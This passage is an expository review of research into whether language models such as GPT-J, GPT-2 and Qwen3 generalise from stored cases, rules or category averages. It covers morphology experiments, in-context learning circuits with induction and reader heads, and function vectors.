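The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why the programs disagree. The MGL applied its rule for -tive and chose -ity. The type-based GCM also chose -ity, as 88 real adjectives in -lative have a noun in -ity and 27 have one in -ness. But some of the closest neighbours have very common nouns in -ness. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so if "manipulative" were the only neighbour, -ness would get 98% of the token-based vote. The token-based GCM and GPT-J both chose -ness.

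### How much the margins show

Even the best program leaves about 30% of GPT-J's choices in the variable classes unexplained, and its lead over the MGL is small. With 50 adjectives per ending, leads of 0.046 and 0.026 amount to 2.3 and 1.3 adjectives per prompt.

How words were counted also mattered more than the choice between cases and rules. The type-based GCM did worse than either version of the MGL on both variable endings, so an experimenter who had tried only the type-based versions would have concluded that GPT-J used rules. Similarity combined with word counts fitted GPT-J best. The effect of counting also shows in "pepulative", for which the two versions of the GCM give different answers.

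It helps to look only at the inputs on which two programs disagree. When there are two possible answers, the network must match exactly one of them on each such input. If the programs disagree on a proportion $d$ of all inputs, and the first leads by $\Delta$ in overall accuracy, then the network matches the first on this proportion of the disagreements:

$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\Delta}{2d}$$

Hofmann and colleagues report that their cognitive models agreed on only 54% of the adjectives in -ive and -ous, which makes $d$ 0.46. Over the two endings together, the token-based GCM leads the type-based MGL by 0.038, so $p$ is about 0.54, meaning that GPT-J matched the GCM on about 54% of the adjectives where the two models disagreed. If the reported agreement counts only adjectives on which all four versions of the cognitive models agreed, this pair may have disagreed less often, but even at $d=0.3$,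 $p$ rises only to 0.56.

Some of the unexplained 30% may be impossible for any such program to explain. The GCM and the MGL give one answer per adjective, whereas GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt. If GPT-J chose -ness for an adjective on 9 of the 12 prompts, a program with a single answer could match at most 75% of the 12 choices. The GCM also compares only the forms of words, so it would miss any influence of meaning.

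The result carries over poorly to GPT-4, which Hofmann and colleagues asked directly for its preferred noun. The token-based GCM matched 80% of GPT-4's choices on -ous but only 50% on -ive, which is chance level. The token-based MGL matched 76% and 48%.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues later published a journal version under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, accepted in February 2025. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, described the models as generalising in a "surprisingly human-like way". That description is hard to reconcile with the preprint's results, in which 22 English speakers judged the same invented adjectives. For all four endings, GPT-J matched the majority's choices less well than the MGL and both versions of the GCM did, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-J on -ive and -ous. People's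 choices were closest to those of the type-based GCM, so they too seem to generalise from cases, but without giving common words so much extra weight.

### Frequent words and rare words

Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on real words. They chose adjectives with ten different endings, including very regular ones such as -less and -ish, for which only one of the two possible nouns, in -ity or -ness, occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log-probability between the noun that occurs and the one that doesn't. They argue that if GPT-J formed "selfishness" by a rule each time, its confidence shouldn't depend on how often the word had occurred in training. But for every ending and every prompt, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about nouns that occur ten times or fewer. The effect was larger for endings that divide more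 evenly between -ity and -ness. They conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of these endings.

This is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual words. It also chose the noun that is more common in the Pile for 89.5% of 48,995 adjectives, and for 84% of those ending in -ive, where the ending alone is a poor guide. But a network can store familiar words without using them to process new ones. Training raises the probability of whatever text occurs, so even a network that had learned to add -ness after -ish would assign a higher probability to "selfishness" each time it was trained on the word. The frequency effect is therefore evidence against the theory that regular forms are never stored, but it doesn't rule out a network that remembers familiar words and applies a rule to unfamiliar ones.

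### Classifiers trained on the demonstrations

An experimenter can make the comparison without access to the model's training text when the cases are in the prompt. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave the same demonstrations to three language models and two simple classifiers. Their six datasets covered news topics, sentiment, offensive language and whether a person or a machine had written a text. The demonstrations for each test input were the 1, 10, 20 or 30 training texts with the closest embeddings. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, produced the embeddings. One classifier gave the test input the most common label among these neighbours. The other, logistic regression, learned a weight for each word from the same texts and combined the weights of the words in the test input to choose a label.

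Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of inputs on which two classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each classifier uses each label. The correction can be large. On the offensive-language dataset, with ten demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the neighbours' vote on about 93% of test inputs, but kappa was only 0.33, because both nearly always answered "offensive".

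They conclude that in-context learning is somewhat closer to nearest-neighbour voting than to logistic regression. The table gives the average of their kappas over the six datasets. Each individual kappa comes from 50 test inputs.

| Language model | Vote, 10 demonstrations | Regression, 10 | Vote, 20 demonstrations | Regression, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
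| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Voting is ahead in five of the six comparisons, but regression has the largest lead, for Llama with 20 demonstrations. Voting used Sentence-BERT to compare whole texts, while regression had only word statistics from 10 or 20 texts. A small lead for voting could therefore come from its better text representation rather than from its use of cases.

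The differences between datasets are much larger. With ten demonstrations, kappa between GPT-4o-mini and the vote was 0.87 on both news datasets but 0.03 on distinguishing human-written from machine-written text. Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute this to how relevant the demonstrations were. One annotator marked whether each demonstration was relevant to its test input, and they correlated each dataset's average relevance with its kappa. For GPT-4o-mini and voting, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one demonstration to 0.80 with 20.

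The explanation is plausible, because a language model with unhelpful demonstrations can rely on what it learned in training instead. On film reviews with 20 demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time and the vote 73%. But each correlation is calculated from six datasets, so it must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. For the other two language models, the correlation was only about 0.5 with 20 demonstrations. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect, and propose comparing good and bad demonstrations on the same dataset with the same model.

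### The majority label as a confound

A language model can agree with the vote without matching anything by similarity. Sentence-BERT had already done the matching when it chose the demonstrations, and the classifier then only counted their labels. A language model that ignored the test input and gave the most common label in its prompt would agree with this classifier every time.

Narnoli and Surdeanu consider a related worry, that the demonstrations might all have the same label. On AG News, one of the news datasets, all ten demonstrations had the same label for 49% of test inputs, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote in 99.4% of those cases. When the labels were mixed, it still agreed 82% of the time. However, a mixed set usually has a majority too, so this doesn't show whether the model was matching cases or counting labels.

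They also tried weighting each neighbour's vote by its similarity score, which made almost no difference to accuracy. Cosine scores for the closest texts may be too alike to change the result. If six of ten demonstrations have label A and similarity 0.6, and the other four have label B and similarity 0.8, label A still wins by 3.6 to 3.2. Label B would win by 0.54 to 0.11 under the GCM's exponential similarity, with 1 minus the cosine as the distance and a sensitivity of 10. A program that weighted votes this way could disagree with the majority often enough to be a useful test.

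Two classifiers can also agree because both are right. On AG News with ten demonstrations, the vote was right 88% of the time and GPT-4o-mini was right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over four equally common labels, they would agree on about 79% of inputs, and kappa would be 0.72. The actual kappa was 0.87, so their errors overlap, but that could be because some news stories are hard for any classifier.

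A better experiment would use five demonstrations of each of two labels, so that counting gives a tie, and vary the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. If the model's answer followed that label, this would be evidence for matching. Researchers can also look inside the model for the components that look up examples in the prompt.

### Averages instead of cases

A learner can also store only the average of each category's cases, which psychologists call a prototype. Suppose category A has cases at 0 and 10 on some scale, category B has two cases at 6, and the test input is at 9. The averages are 5 and 6, so a prototype learner assigns the input to B. The GCM, with a sensitivity of 1, assigns it to A, because the case at 10 is so close to the input that A's total similarity is 0.368, against 0.100 for B.

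Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) compared six learners, including both kinds, in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*. They labelled sentences by which side of a chosen direction they fell on in the language model's internal representations, so that familiar word meanings would help less. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences from labelled demonstrations. Across eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the prototype learner predicted the models' answers best, ahead of one that compared the test input with every stored case and one that used only the closest case.

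This result suggests that where voting fits better than regression, the reason could be that the model uses a summary of each label's demonstrations. But Xiong and colleagues ran their learners on vectors from the last layer, where they also found that, on the easier tasks, the two categories move further apart as demonstrations are added. Earlier layers might already have compared individual cases. A learner that compares individual cases can also be impossible to distinguish from one that uses a summary, because if similarity is a plain dot product, the average similarity to the cases in a category equals the similarity to their average.

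### What GPT-2 learns first

Some researchers have compared learners by what they learn first. A learner that stores examples and generalises later should learn how individual words are used before it learns the patterns of broad classes, while one that starts from broad classes should learn those patterns first. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, using 450 copies of the model saved at different points in training.

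They used four classes of verbs, among them 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell", and 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both of these can precede "to the", but a recipient usually follows a verb of giving and a place follows a verb of motion. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged GPT-2's predictions for the next word over many sentences. To compare two verbs, they measured how far each one's predictions lie from the average of the two:

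$$\text{divergence}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_t\left[P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}\right]$$

Here $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of the next word $t$ after each verb, and $M(t)$ is their average. The formula is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two verbs have identical predictions and about 0.693 when their predictions don't overlap at all. Class-level learning begins when verbs differ significantly more from verbs in the other class than from verbs in their own, and item-level learning begins when verbs within a class start to differ from each other.

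For verbs of giving and motion, the classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class diverged. For the other two classes, which contain verbs such as "meet" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a simple case-based learner that counted which words occurred with each verb. In that learner, individual verbs diverged before the classes separated. They conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions before particulars.

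Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, obtained the same order from learners that have no abstractions. Their simulated learners estimate each verb's predictions from that verb's own observations and share nothing between verbs. The simplest moves smoothly from equal probabilities for all $V$ words towards the verb's true distribution $P_v$:

$$\hat P_v(t)=\frac{1-\alpha}{V}+\alpha P_v(t)$$

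As learning proceeds, $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. In 85% of 5,400 runs, the classes separated before the individual verbs did. The verbs separated first in 12%, and in the remaining 3% the criteria never detected one of the changes.

The class criterion can be met earlier than the item criterion because it compares ranks. The difference between any two verbs' estimates is $\alpha$ times the difference between their true distributions. At $\alpha=0.01$, every difference is a hundredth of its final size, but verbs in different classes already differ more than verbs in the same class, so the class criterion can be met almost at once. The item criterion in the simulations requires an average divergence above 0.01, which takes longer to reach.

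Their second learner counts words and adds a constant $k$ to every count. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, every word starts with a probability of 0.001. A single observation raises the observed word's probability to 0.092 if $k=0.01$, but only to 0.002 if $k=1$. At $k=0.1$ or below, individual verbs diverged before the classes did in at least 98% of runs. At $k=0.5$ the two orders were about equally common, and at $k=1$ the classes diverged first in 70% of runs and the individual verbs in 17%. The order depended on how much a single observation changed the learner's probabilities, even though every version was a pure memoriser.

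Jian and Manning's measurements still describe GPT-2 small accurately. The model doesn't learn the peculiarities of single verbs before it begins to distinguish the classes, which is good evidence against a memoriser that reacts strongly to each observation. Jian and Manning might also reply that in their main experiment they looked for any increase in divergence within a class, and used a rise of 0.01 only to date changes in a second experiment. With the looser criterion, the simplest simulated learner would show both changes much closer together. That would still not show that GPT-2 forms abstract classes, and for two of their four classes the changes did begin together.

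Houghton and Kapatsinski show that the kind of learner can't be identified from the order. They don't claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and their simulated learners are unlikely to explain it completely, because these learners have no information about verbs they weren't trained on. They also don't generalise from cases as the GCM would, by letting "sell" influence predictions for a new verb of giving.

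A more informative experiment would teach the network a new verb from a few sentences about going to "the airport", then check whether "the scene" also becomes more probable after that verb. A model that memorises each verb separately predicts no change. A model with abstract classes and a model that compares verbs both predict an increase, so another test would be needed to distinguish them.

### Choosing the rival models and scoring them

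The simulated memorisers illustrate a way to check an analysis before testing any network. Experimenters generate answers with each rival program, run the planned analysis on those answers, and see whether it identifies the program that produced them. If the analysis often classifies a case-based program's answers as rule-based, it will be no more reliable on a neural network.

The case-based and rule-based programs should have the same information. If one compares whole texts and the other counts words, one may score higher because of its input rather than its method. Several versions of each are also worth trying, since the choice between counting types and counting tokens changed which program came closest to GPT-J. The comparison should also include programs that use neither cases nor interesting rules, such as one that always gives the most common label. Otherwise a case-based program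 may get credit for agreement that any sensible program would achieve.

The experimenter also needs enough words on which the two programs disagree. Hofmann and colleagues had about 46, because the programs disagreed on 46% of the 100 adjectives in the two variable classes. If a network follows one program on 70% of such words, 46 words give an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the true figure is 54%, the same chance requires about 1,200 such words, which would mean inventing some 2,700 adjectives. Testing each word with more prompts gives a steadier answer for that word, but is no substitute for testing more words.

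No fixed level of agreement between a program and the network is high enough on its own, because its significance depends on the lowest and highest scores to be expected. A score of 0.70 means little if giving the same answer every time scores 0.68. Experimenters can estimate the upper limit from how consistently the network answers when they reword the prompt. If a constant answer scores 0.60 and the upper limit is 0.75, a program that scores 0.70 has covered two thirds of the range between them, but it has covered only 29% if the upper limit is 0.95.

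A program that reaches the limit might still use a different method from the network, so it should also predict how the network's answers change when the cases change. For "pepulative", the token-based GCM predicts that GPT-J would lean more towards -ity if its training text had contained no "manipulativeness". The MGL predicts no change, because its rule for -tive would still apply. Testing this would require training a second model, though perhaps a much smaller one.

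## Finding where a language model looks up examples in its prompt

An experimenter can record which attention heads attend to each demonstration in a prompt and then change what those heads receive. This can show whether the model matches the test input to the demonstrations or only counts their labels. Researchers first studied the simplest kind of lookup, in which a model continues text that has already appeared once in the prompt.

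### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that work together to look up examples in the prompt. For example, the prompt might be the five tokens "letter 2 parcel 5 letter", and the model has to predict the sixth.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "2" now holds the information that "letter" came just before, and the position of "5" holds the same information about "parcel".
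2. At the last "letter", the second head has a query vector that matches any key carrying the information "letter came just before". It therefore attends to "2" and makes "2" more probable as the next token.

The second head is the induction head. If the matching position scores 4 and the other four positions score 0, softmax gives "2" a weight of 54.6/58.6, or 0.93. The head is computing a similarity-weighted vote. Each case is a token and the token that followed it, and two tokens match only if they are identical.

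The second step needs the result of the first, so ordinary single-layer transformers don't develop induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, single-layer models also became much better at using their context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

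Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, so their evidence for those is only correlational.

They also proposed that induction heads in large models match more loosely, in a "nearest neighbor" way. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copies repeated text and also handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to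 "grey bird", which shares the word "bird". This head matched by category, but it is a single hand-picked example.

### What a label token stores

In the Stanford University preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) trace a lookup of this kind from the demonstrations to the answer. They studied Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which have three or four billion parameters each. Each prompt has up to twelve demonstrations, one per line, made up of a short sentence, an arrow and a label. The test input comes last, followed by an arrow with no label. The label might be "foo" for every pleasant sentence and "bar" for every complaint, so the model can't have learned in training what the labels mean.

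Each prompt's score is its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The margin is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a change of 0.69 nats doubles or halves the odds of the correct label.

Most of their experiments use pairs of prompts that differ in only one span of tokens. They use activation patching to copy keys, values or head outputs from one prompt into the other, and measure how much of the difference in margin this transfers.

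Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced this change exactly, but Gao and Gao prove that the same would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Patching fewer layers shows that the values hold the label's identity. Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 of 36 reproduced 86% of the change. In the eight heads that match most sharply, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it the opposite way, by +0.56 nats.

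Next they kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats, which divides the odds of the correct label by about 18. In the same eight heads, the effect now came through the keys, which carried −0.55 nats, while the values carried +0.10. Gao and Gao also attribute −2.35 nats to the keys of layers 21 to 29, although their list of results gives that figure for keys and values together. The total effect was much smaller in the other two models, at −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama.

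Each label token thus stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao call such a position a slot. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label token back to its sentence and write the class into the label token's residual stream. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads.

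These heads write along a single direction for each task, so an experimenter can add that direction by hand. The models never learned to label words by parity, however many demonstrations they got. When Gao and Gao added the class direction to the matching label tokens and to the test input, accuracy on parity prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Evidently, the rest of the lookup could use a class that the model had failed to write.

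### Matching the test input and copying a label

The model gives its answer at the final arrow, so information about the test input's class has to reach that position. In Qwen3-4B, two attention heads in layers 22 and 23 carry much of it there. Copying only their outputs from a prompt whose test input belongs to the other class changed the margin by −0.53 nats, which is 40% of the effect of changing the test input itself. The effect for random pairs of heads from the same layers was less than 0.05.

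The direction these two heads write is almost unrelated to the one stored at the label tokens (their cosine is 0.07), so comparing the residual streams directly could miss the match between a test input and a case of the same class. The match appears only after the query and key matrices transform the residual streams.

About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the test input with the classes stored at the label tokens, and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. They used one set of prompts to choose twenty readers, then removed all twenty at once on a new set. This lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

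Removing any one reader had an effect of at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao point out that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. That explains why there are several readers, but not why there are ninety. They also removed seventeen of the twenty readers and amplified the outputs of the other three fourfold. With rare words as labels, removing the seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and the amplification only reduced that loss to 0.46, so the seventeen must contribute something that the three lack.

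Another group of 24 heads works against whichever label came last. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Although these heads weaken the model's correct answers, they also counter the readers' bias towards recent demonstrations. Without them, the model tends to choose the last label in the prompt.

These are the main results for Qwen3-4B, in nats:

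| Change | Effect on margin | 95% interval | Control | Effect of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | −7.43 to −6.94 | none | |
| Change one sentence's class | −2.87 | −3.13 to −2.62 | new sentence, same class | +0.08 |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.95 to −0.55 | 20 random heads | +0.02 |
| Remove 24 opposing heads | +1.39 | +0.88 to +1.88 | 24 random heads | +0.22 |

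### The signal that opens the lookup

Gao and Gao point out that copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake, because few texts include demonstrations. In these models, the lookup depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. The model produced the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

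Sixteen heads in the early layers of Qwen3-4B attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token. Other heads gather this information at the final arrow, where it affects how much attention the readers give to the first token of the prompt. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a reader with nothing to copy puts its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. One strong reader put 21% of its attention on the first token when labels repeated and 91% when none did.

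Gao and Gao found the direction in the residual stream that carries the repeat signal. Adding this direction to the residual stream on prompts without repeated labels lowered the first token's score relative to the matching label tokens by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers of the signal. Random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats. But the account is incomplete, because removing the sixteen early heads took away only about half of the signal.

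They also trained a small transformer on a version of the task. When copying a label that hadn't repeated was never rewarded, a repeat signal appeared in every run that learned the task. It appeared in no run when copying always gave the right answer.

This affects how to run the partial-exposure test on a prompt. If AX and AW share a label and BW has another, one label repeats. The cue-conflict control has only AX and BW, so no label repeats and the model may not look up the examples at all. Repeating each demonstration in every condition would avoid this confound.

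### A formula for the readers' attention

Each reader applies softmax to all positions in the prompt. Gao and Gao use this to predict $m$, the share of a reader's attention that goes to label tokens of the matching class:

$$m=\frac{ka}{ka+(N-k)+C}$$

Of the $N$ label tokens, $k$ follow sentences of the same class as the test input. Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, each of these $k$ tokens has weight $a$, each other label token has weight 1, and the first token and all the remaining positions have a combined weight of $C$. Each head therefore has only two constants to fit, $a$ and $C$.

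Suppose a head has $a=9$ and $C=12$. With twelve demonstrations in two classes, six match, and $m$ is 54/(54+6+12), or 0.75. If the twelve are in six classes instead, two match, and $m$ falls to 18/(18+10+12), or 0.45. The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B have similar values of $m$, from 0.6 to 0.8 for two classes and about 0.45 for six.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations in two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That is an easy standard for some of these heads, because the fit includes any head that puts at least 3% of its attention on label tokens, which is less than a third of the allowed error.

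The harder test was to use the same constants to predict results on new kinds of prompt. When each class had only one demonstration, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. In the example above, with four classes, the predicted share would be 9/(9+3+12), or 0.375.

The formula failed with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had defined success as a median error below 0.07, but the median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The formula overestimated attention to matching labels for over 90% of heads. One head put 0.18 of its attention on matching label tokens when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, whereas the formula predicts a rise from 0.18 to about 0.25 for a head that puts most of its attention elsewhere.

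Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the cases in the matching class. This differs from Nosofsky's GCM, where adding similar cases to a category increases its total similarity. A fixed total is closer to taking an average, and may be related to Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues' finding that a learner that stores category averages predicts language models' answers best. But the prompts gave every class the same number of demonstrations. A more direct test would give one class three demonstrations and the other nine, to see whether the larger class gains any advantage.

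### Looking up a category

In the most informative control for case-based generalisation, Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length. On average, this changed the margin by only +0.08 nats, compared with −2.87 when the class changed, and no patch from these prompts moved the average by more than 0.06. If the model compared whole sentences, replacing one complaint with a very different one should often change the margin.

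They conclude that only the class of a stored sentence affects the answer. If so, the model answers from remembered cases but judges their similarity almost entirely by class. A complaint about cold soup would match a complaint about a late train as well as it matches another complaint about soup. In the GCM, this would correspond to putting all the feature weight on class. The single direction written at the label tokens supports this reading, since one direction can encode how strongly a sentence expresses its class but not what the sentence is about.

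Such a learner can behave like a rule-based one, as the GCM can in the partial-exposure test. But it still stores each demonstration separately, with its class and label, and changing the class or the label can change the answer.

However, individual sentences could still matter even if the average change is near zero. The 95% interval for the same-class replacement, based on 168 prompts, runs from −0.07 to +0.23 nats. If the prompts were independent, an interval this wide implies that the change varied between them with a standard deviation of about 1 nat. A model that compared whole sentences would also show an average near zero if the new sentence was closer to the test input as often as it was further away.

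Some of this variation probably comes from sentences that express their class more clearly than others. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of resemblance by choosing replacements that are closer to the test input in topic and wording but express the class equally strongly. If the margin rose consistently, individual resemblance would matter. For now, lookup by category is the better-supported account, but Gao and Gao have not excluded a smaller effect of resemblance.

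### How far this account extends

Gao and Gao studied a narrow setting, mostly classifying sentences into two classes, with at most twelve demonstrations and single-token labels. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads they identified in Qwen3-4B still did the lookup in the version trained to follow instructions. They did not study longer tasks or larger models.

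Llama's repeat signal is also weaker than Qwen's, and Llama still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Heads that matter in one model therefore may not have counterparts in another.

To test whether the set of heads they had identified was complete, Gao and Gao kept only those heads and replaced the outputs of all others at the final arrow. In Qwen3-4B, keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. Keeping a larger set of 189 gave a higher margin than the intact model, because many of the heads left out push the output away from the answer. The label tokens were computed normally in these runs, so the test covers how the model reads the cases but not how it writes them.

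When labels have meanings of their own, a model's answers depend partly on what it already knows. Gao and Gao used "animal" and "food" to label sentences about animals and food, and similar words for other topics. Qwen3-4B's average margin for the demonstrated label was 5.40 nats. When they swapped the words, so that the demonstrations contradicted the meanings, the margin fell to 0.35 nats. Half the sum of these figures, about 2.9 nats, is due to the demonstrations. Half the difference, about 2.5 nats, or nearly half of the original margin, is due to the meanings the model already knew. An experimenter who wants to study cases in the prompt should use arbitrary labels or run both versions.

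When the labels were exchanged, the model with 8 billion parameters followed the demonstrations more than the one with 0.6 billion. Its margin was +1.05 nats, compared with −0.03 for the smaller model.

### When one demonstration conflicts with the rest

Changing a sentence's class while keeping its label creates a demonstration that contradicts the others. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied such contradictions in tasks where the model must infer a rule. In one task, the demonstrations show the results of an unknown arithmetic operation, which the model must apply to new numbers. They changed one result to fit a different operation.

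Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points over all models and tasks, and by as much as 58. It still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. When the altered demonstration changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed the altered operation 81% of the time.

If every demonstration had equal weight in a vote, one could not outvote the other seven. So if these models work by weighted voting, the odd demonstration must sometimes get more than half of the weight. Its position in the prompt also affected the result, although every demonstration was equally good evidence for the rule.

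Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operations in the middle layers, but clear preferences between them appeared only in late layers. They identified two kinds of attention head. One kind, mostly in early and middle layers, attends heavily to particular positions and changes its output sharply when the demonstration there changes. The other, mostly in late layers, gives the correct operation less support once a conflict appears. Removing five to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while removing random heads reduced it. But in Qwen3-4B the gain never exceeded 2%, so these heads explain only a small part of the problem in that model.

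### Demonstrations compressed into a vector

On another account, the model works out the task from its demonstrations and then no longer needs the individual cases. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found attention heads whose outputs represent the task. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, then inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled labels and checked whether the right answer became more probable. A function vector is the sum of the averages from the heads that raised this probability most. Other researchers have taken a similar "task vector" from the residual stream at a single position.

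*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups hardly overlap, but function-vector heads also tend to score highly as induction heads, so removing one group can remove part of the other. To avoid this, when the main test removed one group, it kept any head in the top 2% for the other role.

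With that precaution, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt explain that earlier work had pointed to induction heads because they matter more for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much the model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens, than for accuracy on tasks with demonstrations.

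The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. Yin and Steinhardt describe tasks in which the correct output doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that copies a label from the prompt can't supply it. When the answer does appear there, induction heads can be essential. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

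The two kinds of head may be related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. Todd and colleagues found that the most effective heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, where the readers also attend. But averaging a head's output over test inputs would hide a lookup, because if a reader copies "foo" for half of the inputs and "bar" for the other half, its average output favours neither.

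### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, separate what a head takes from the demonstrations from what it takes from the rest of the prompt:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output, $u'$ is what the output would be if the head gave no attention to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is the weighted sum of the demonstrations' value vectors. If a head gives 75% of its attention to demonstrations, $w$ is 0.25. With $u'=0.4$ and $b=0.6$, the output is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.7$.

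This equation holds for every attention head, so it isn't evidence for any particular mechanism. Experiments have to show whether $w$ and $b$ stay similar enough across test inputs for their averages to replace the demonstrations. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues call these averages a task operator. In their tests, Qwen3-8B got zero percent correct on all four tasks without demonstrations.

| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
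|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Reverse | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Deduplicate | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

A fixed vector works well for Uppercase but mostly fails on Reverse, where the output depends on the whole input. The task operator does better because it rescales what each head computes from the new input and acts at more positions.

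These results show that a model often doesn't need the individual demonstrations once it has a summary of their effect. They don't contradict Gao and Gao, because none of these four tasks requires the model to find an arbitrary label by matching classes. A model might look up labels when the answer is in the prompt and use a summary of the demonstrations when it has to compute the answer. Testing the same heads on both kinds of task would show whether this is true.

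### Demonstrations as training data

A third account compares in-context learning to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Gao and Gao credit earlier researchers with showing that, for linear regression, attention can carry out such steps within a single run of the model, but found no such steps in their own circuit.

The contrast with a lookup is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on the demonstrations. Its prediction for the test input is then

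$$\hat y(x^*)=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x^*)$$

One step of gradient descent is a form of case-based generalisation. Each case contributes its own label, weighted by a dot product, but the weights are not normalised as they would be with softmax.

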